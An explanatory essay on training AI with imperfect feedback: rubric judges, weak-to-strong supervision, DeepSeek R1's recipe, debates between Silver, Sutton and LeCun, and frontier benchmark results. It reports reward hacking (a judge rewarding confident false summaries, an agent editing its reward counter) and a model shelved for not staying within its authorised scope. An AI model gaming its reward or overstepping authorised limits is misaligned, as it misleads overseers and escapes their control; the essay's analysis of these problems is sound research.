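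In the other direction, training on chat improved mathematics as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where training with the verifier still had a small advantage. The chat prompts probably did not teach the model much mathematics. Just 1,000 of them raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4%, achieving more than half of the final gain, which suggests that almost any sensible reward brings out an ability the model already has.

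The gains in code may come partly from better formatting. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training, far below the 4-billion-parameter model, but reached 85% to 90% afterwards. On MATH-500, however, Yin and colleagues checked the errors and found that the improvement came mostly from better reasoning.

### How to reward work that has no answer key

When a reward model learns from people's choices between two responses, training usually fits its scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to those choices with this formula:

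$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is the same formula as for question difficulty, with the second response in place of the question. A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Developers can also skip the reward model and have a language model compare the answers in a group directly, rewarding each answer by the share of comparisons it wins. This reward depends only on how an answer compares with others in its group, so the best of eight bad answers still gets a high reward.

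A rubric makes the standard explicit. Suppose the task is to summarise a medical study for the general public, and the developer writes four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the main finding correctly | 5 |
| Gives the number of participants | 2 |
| Names the study's main limitation | 2 |
| Explains technical terms | 1 |

A judge, usually a language model, reads each summary and marks each criterion as met or not. A summary that meets all but the third gets 8 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.8. If the other three summaries in its group get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the group's mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21. GRPO then gives the best summary an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41, and training proceeds as it would with a verifier.

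Suppose the worst summary, which gave only the number of participants, also confidently states a false finding and an invented limitation. A judge that does not check these against the study awards seven more points. The summary's reward rises to 0.9, the highest in the group, so training reinforces it most. Splitting the judgment into parts helps only if the judge can assess each part. Qualities that the rubric's author left out, such as good organisation, also earn no reward.

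If a judge scores every answer too low by the same amount, subtracting the group's mean cancels the error. Errors matter when they favour some answers over others. This happens, for example, when a judge favours long responses, or when the judge and the reward model share biases that people do not, which Yin and colleagues' evaluation could not exclude. The two judges in that evaluation ranked the models in the same order, but Gemini gave the chat-trained model 21.9 and Qwen2 gave it 61.2, so neither number is an absolute measure of quality.

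In the same experiments, replacing the verifier with a learned reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points when the training prompts came from several subjects, and kept every mathematics score within 1.5 points. With mathematics prompts, the same change added only 4.4 points. A reward for open-ended quality therefore needs prompts whose responses can vary in quality. Training on chat also kept its advantage after a correction for length and formatting on a second benchmark, so longer answers do not explain it. But because language models supplied both the reward and the final scores, these gains are less certain than gains on a test with an answer key.

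### When the student falls below its supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found that a naively trained student is often less accurate than its supervisor when the data differ from the supervisor's training data.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a supervisor has learned to tell cows from camels partly by the background, a spurious correlation that holds in most photographs. It is right on 90% of animals in their usual setting and on 40% of those in an unusual one. A student that can recognise the two kinds of photograph learns the more common label in each, so it gets every usual case right and every unusual one wrong. If unusual cases make up a share $b$ of the data, then

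$$\text{supervisor} = 0.9 - 0.5b, \qquad \text{student} = 1 - b.$$

When 10% of cases are unusual, the student scores 90% and its supervisor 85%, but when half are unusual, the student scores only 50% and the supervisor 65%. They score the same when 20% of cases are unusual.

The same paper proposes a remedy called RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors while it trains the student. The paper reports improvements of more than 30% over other methods on shifted data, in tasks including images, text and human preferences. RAVEN gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors, which is reassuring, though Li and Cai's proof shows that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher. Reweighting can't help much if every supervisor relies on the same background.

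Sometimes the meaning of the feedback changes as well as the cases. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this supervision drift and studies it in gene-expression data. Predictors trained in one setting kept some of their accuracy in a different cell line, but not on measurements taken later in the experiment. A more powerful method did better on familiar data but still failed on the later measurements, where its predictions were worse than guessing the average. This is a single case from biology, but it suggests that a stronger student may not compensate for outdated feedback. Anthropic's automated method may have failed on production data for a related reason, since the strong model's preferences were much less informative there.

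A developer can often see that the inputs have changed, but not whether the supervisor is still right about them. To find out, the developer needs to reliably check a small sample of each kind of case. For the cows and camels, checking 100 photographs of each kind would measure the supervisor's accuracy with a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 40%. This works only for tasks where somebody can establish the correct answer.

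## Do today's most capable systems show that imperfect feedback is enough?

Most of the experiments so far used models with a few billion parameters and tested one kind of feedback at a time. Developers train their most capable models, known as frontier models, on far more data and with several kinds of feedback together, much of it imperfect. These models perform impressively, but whether that shows imperfect feedback is enough depends on how broad and reliable their competence is, and on which part of the training produced it.

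### How developers train a frontier model

Laboratories publish little about how they train their newest models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its recipe for the reasoning model R1 in unusual detail in January 2025:

1. Pretrain a base model on trillions of tokens of text.
2. Fine-tune it on thousands of worked solutions with long reasoning.
3. Run reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with rewards from answer keys and tests.
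4. Sample many answers from the resulting model, keep the good ones, add examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tune the base model on the whole set of about 800,000.
5. Run reinforcement learning again, with answer keys and tests for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for everything else.

Each kind of feedback in this recipe has its own faults.

| Feedback | Source | Main faults |
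|---|---|---|
| The next token | Existing text | Dense, but includes people's errors |
| Worked solutions | People or earlier models | Dense, but biased towards their authors' habits |
| Pass-or-fail marks | Answer keys and unit tests | Sparse, and sometimes wrong |
| Preference scores | Reward models trained on people's choices | Noisy and biased |

DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of step 3 because it had found them prone to reward hacking. The long run of reinforcement learning that made R1 good at reasoning therefore relied on the most exact feedback available.

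The balance between these stages may be very different in newer models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It scaled up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 but soon retired that model, and developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning instead. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025.

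### Could a reward be enough by itself?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the boldest case for learning from feedback. They imagine an agent that receives one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move stones. To collect more, it might have to persuade people to help, invent machinery or set up a company. The reward is sparse and has no obvious connection with intelligence, but earning a lot of it requires many abilities. Silver and colleagues therefore expect general intelligence to depend much more on the richness of the environment than on the choice of reward.

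Silver and colleagues make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, which describes what a very successful agent would have to be able to do. The second is a conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in a rich environment will acquire those abilities in practice. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and accept that learning can fail in some artificial environments.

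Roitblat, replying in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it was asserted repeatedly without specific evidence. Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes the assumption that a single number can represent everything an intelligent agent has to balance.

The evidence on systematic errors also suggests that the pebble reward requires many abilities only if collecting pebbles is the easiest way to score points. An agent that can edit the counter needs only that skill. A richer environment requires more abilities of an agent that actually collects pebbles, but it may also contain more shortcuts. Even if the agent became broadly capable, it would use its abilities to get pebbles and might do nothing useful for anyone else.

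Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgments usually impose "an impenetrable ceiling" on an agent, because it can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who predicts from the recipe that it will be good is prejudging it. They also describe a health assistant that would learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's satisfaction would adjust how much each measurement counted, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of automatic learning.

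Raters do limit what a system can learn, but in fewer cases than this wording suggests. The weak-to-strong experiments showed that a student can outperform its supervisor if it doesn't learn the supervisor's errors. Raters hold a system back when they consistently score the best strategy below a familiar one, because more training then moves the system away from the best strategy. It helps to have raters judge results, since a person can recognise a good result without understanding how it was produced.

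But grounded rewards can also be noisy, sparse or biased. Resting heart rate changes with illness and stress as well as fitness, and a language learner may take only a few exams a year. Silver and Sutton count likes as grounded signals, and OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up button showed how biased those can be. Silver and Sutton expect developers to correct a bad reward as people show concern about its effects, though they accept that this can't guarantee perfect alignment. The correction also depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is hardest when the agent's work is too complicated to check.

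Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human mathematics and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. But a formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, shows what a system can learn from exact feedback. They concede that agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems, and that human data supplied the breadth those agents lacked.

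### How much comes from pretraining?

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, gave the opposing view its best-known image when he compared intelligence to a cake (Synced, 2019). Learning without labels is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In 2019 he changed the bulk of the cake to self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself, as in pretraining.

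LeCun (2022) estimated on a lecture slide that supervised learning provides between 10 and 10,000 bits of information per example, and reinforcement learning only a few bits for some examples. On this view, a reward can't teach a model chemistry or French, but it can select among things the model has already learned. *Position* (2026), a position paper for the ICML 2026 conference, concludes that developers should use reinforcement learning to adjust pretrained models, not as the default way to create abilities from scratch.

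This fits much of the evidence on elicitation. It explains why eight examples can be enough, why a thousand chat prompts can improve mathematics, and why the same weak reward helps one family of models and not another.

Supporters of reward can reply that a model can't select what its data don't contain. Silver and colleagues remark that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Counting the bits in the reward doesn't settle the question either, because an agent also learns from what it observes, as the coding agent did when it found a function's new name in the documentation.

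Both sides can use animals as evidence. Khire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) summarises an interview in which Karpathy pointed out that zebras can walk at birth, which they can't have learned by trial and error. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025) reports his broader conclusion that evolution gives animal brains powerful prior knowledge. Silver and colleagues had already accepted that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to flee a lion, but they regard evolution as another process that maximises a reward, namely reproductive success.

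If that reply is right, reward might be enough in principle, but this is little help to a developer. Evolution worked on enormous populations over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody can repeat that process to train a model. Pretraining on human text provides a starting point with a fraction of the computation, so it may still be necessary in practice.

### Why some researchers expect the recipe to fail

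LeCun doubts that better reinforcement learning, or more self-supervised learning from text, will be enough. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that language had turned out to be easy but the real world had not (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He argued that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. Teenagers learn to drive in hours, but there are still no fully autonomous cars that can drive anywhere. His alternative, described in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), is to build world models that learn to predict the consequences of actions.

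He also compares how much data a language model and a child take in. In the version that Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports, a large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around two megabytes of visual data per second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. The totals are similar, so the argument depends on the kind of data. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and the number of bytes does not measure how much there is to learn. But the comparison makes it plausible that text leaves out things every child knows.

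Like LeCun, Silver and Sutton want agents that build world models and plan with them. They differ from him mainly over whether an agent should learn chiefly by pursuing rewards or by observing. Neither side claims that rewarding a language model for correct answers in mathematics will produce a robot that can clean a kitchen.

Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses an interview in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of neural networks, claims that companies have surrounded their models with ordinary programming since late 2023 and do not like to admit it. Such a program, known as a harness, carries out the model's requests, manages its memory and selects the information it receives. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. By one estimate, 98.4% of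 that code was infrastructure around a simple loop that runs the model and carries out its requests.

That percentage measures the amount of code, not how much the harness contributes to success. The same harness with a much weaker model would achieve little. Marcus's point still matters for interpreting test results, because a better harness can raise a score without any change to the model.

According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, Karpathy said in 2025 that reward functions for intellectual tasks are unreliable and easy to manipulate, and he hoped for more training in interactive environments, where a model acts and sees the results. Silver and Sutton recommend something similar, although Karpathy expected the main difficulty to be building enough varied, high-quality environments.

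Some of his other doubts soon became outdated. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, he said that coding models had been of little use for an unusual project because they kept mistaking it for ordinary code. In an April 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), he described OpenAI's best coding model working for an hour to restructure an entire code base. He attributed this progress partly to tests, which give programming an explicit reward that writing lacks, and partly to programming's greater value to business customers, which leads companies to put more people to work on it.

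### How broad are the best systems?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of its environments, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

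A rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that models have become better at adapting to unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that imperfect feedback is enough, because each puzzle has an exact condition for success, and a developer can build similar puzzles and train a model on them with exact rewards. The test therefore shows that models can transfer what they learned to new puzzles, but not necessarily to a kind of task on which they received no direct feedback.

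Broader measures also show rapid progress. Epoch AI reports that its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

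Models that speed up their own development would have to be useful at many kinds of work. But Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers use these models mainly as assistants, and that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the published report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi finds the result unsurprising but alarming, since the report found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

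Tests without an answer key are the most informative about transfer. METR included some in the evaluations it published in November 2026 as evidence about models' ability to speed up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts these results with continued exponential progress on some other tasks.

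If training on checkable work carries over only partly to work that requires judgment, one would expect a lag of this kind, but the lag does not prove that the transfer has stopped. METR's staff may have very particular needs, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many proposals from human researchers they would find useful. Models might also be improving at these tasks from a low starting point. As Karpathy's second reason suggests, developers may have put less effort into skills that are worth less to their customers.

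### How reliable are they?

General competence requires a model to succeed reliably, but headline figures often describe tasks on which it succeeds half the time. METR's usual method assumes that the log odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises. Suppose that halving a task's length doubles a model's odds of success, and that the model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, close to METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model would then have an 80% chance of success (odds of four to one) on three-hour tasks, but a 99% chance (odds of 99 to one) only on tasks of about seven minutes.

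The exact figures depend on how steeply the odds fall, but requiring high reliability always makes the horizon much shorter. Small failure rates also compound. If a model completes each stage of a five-stage project 80% of the time, it finishes the project without help only 33% of the time.

Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was. The problem matters less for the newest models, because their horizons are well beyond 30 minutes. In that range,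 Fithian found that difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length in close to the straight line METR assumes.

Results from real work are weaker than those from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success in its internal research grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the gap to the selection of benchmark tasks, which have to be neat enough for a program to mark. Another possibility is that staff give better models harder and vaguer work, which would hold down their measured success even as they improved.

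People also still contribute to many of the successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An agent that needs one correction in six hours may be extremely useful, but that correction is reliable human feedback, and the task might have failed without it.

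Competence at a task is not enough if a model ignores the limits of its instructions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *AI #188*, Zvi attributes the decision to alignment failures and notes that OpenAI instead released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Training that rewards finished work without penalising unauthorised steps could produce this behaviour, but the test results alone do not show what caused it.

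In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that language models are still unreliable and cites studies in which companies saw little return on their investment. Those studies are indirect evidence, since a company's returns depend on more than whether a tool is reliable. The record of interventions supports his view more directly, but it describes what models can't yet do and doesn't show that better feedback could never fix these failures.

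### Which ingredient did the work?

Even a perfectly broad and reliable system would not show that imperfect feedback was enough, because its developer would also have used pretraining, human examples and exact verifiers. Even with full information about the effect of each ingredient, we may be unable to divide the credit among them. Suppose a model scores 0 with no training, 20 after pretraining alone, 0 after reinforcement learning alone and 80 after both. Reinforcement learning adds 60 points to the score from pretraining alone, and pretraining adds 80 points to the score from reinforcement learning alone. These contributions total 140 points, more than the final score of 80, because each ingredient makes the other more effective. In this example, it makes sense to ask whether each ingredient was necessary, but not what percentage of the score it produced.

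An ablation removes one ingredient and keeps the others. Four ingredients give 16 combinations, and including the harness would double that. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, so no one is likely to train 16 versions of a frontier model. Small models are cheaper to test, but several effects in weak-to-strong training changed with model size.

In one of the more informative large-scale ablations, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the stage of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with answer keys and tests directly followed pretraining. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, so a model can become very good at competition mathematics without that stage. But DeepSeek added the worked solutions for R1 because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The experiment kept both pretraining and nearly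 exact rewards, so it provides little evidence about learning from unreliable rewards.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's solutions. For a model of that size, training on detailed examples worked better than training on pass-or-fail marks. But R1 had itself learned from such marks, so its solutions were a product of earlier reinforcement learning.

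The same mixing occurs in R1's recipe. The reasoning examples in step 4 come from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used correct answers to select many of them. Leaving out the reinforcement learning in step 5 would therefore not remove the verifiers' influence. Pretraining has a similar problem, because newer collections of web text include answers that earlier models wrote.

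Smaller experiments separate the effects of different parts of training more clearly. Yin and colleagues varied the source of the reward, Rahman and colleagues varied how models were prepared before reinforcement learning, and Zhu and Kang varied the accuracy of the answer keys. But their models were far less capable than frontier systems, and none of the experiments tested whether unreliable rewards can teach a model open-ended work it couldn't do before.

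A more direct test would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same examples and exact rewards. One copy would then receive further training with imperfect rewards for open-ended work, while the other would use the same amount of computation for further training with exact rewards. Experts who did not know how either copy was trained would judge both on tasks that neither had practised. If the first copy did better, the imperfect rewards would explain the difference, but not all the abilities that the two copies shared.
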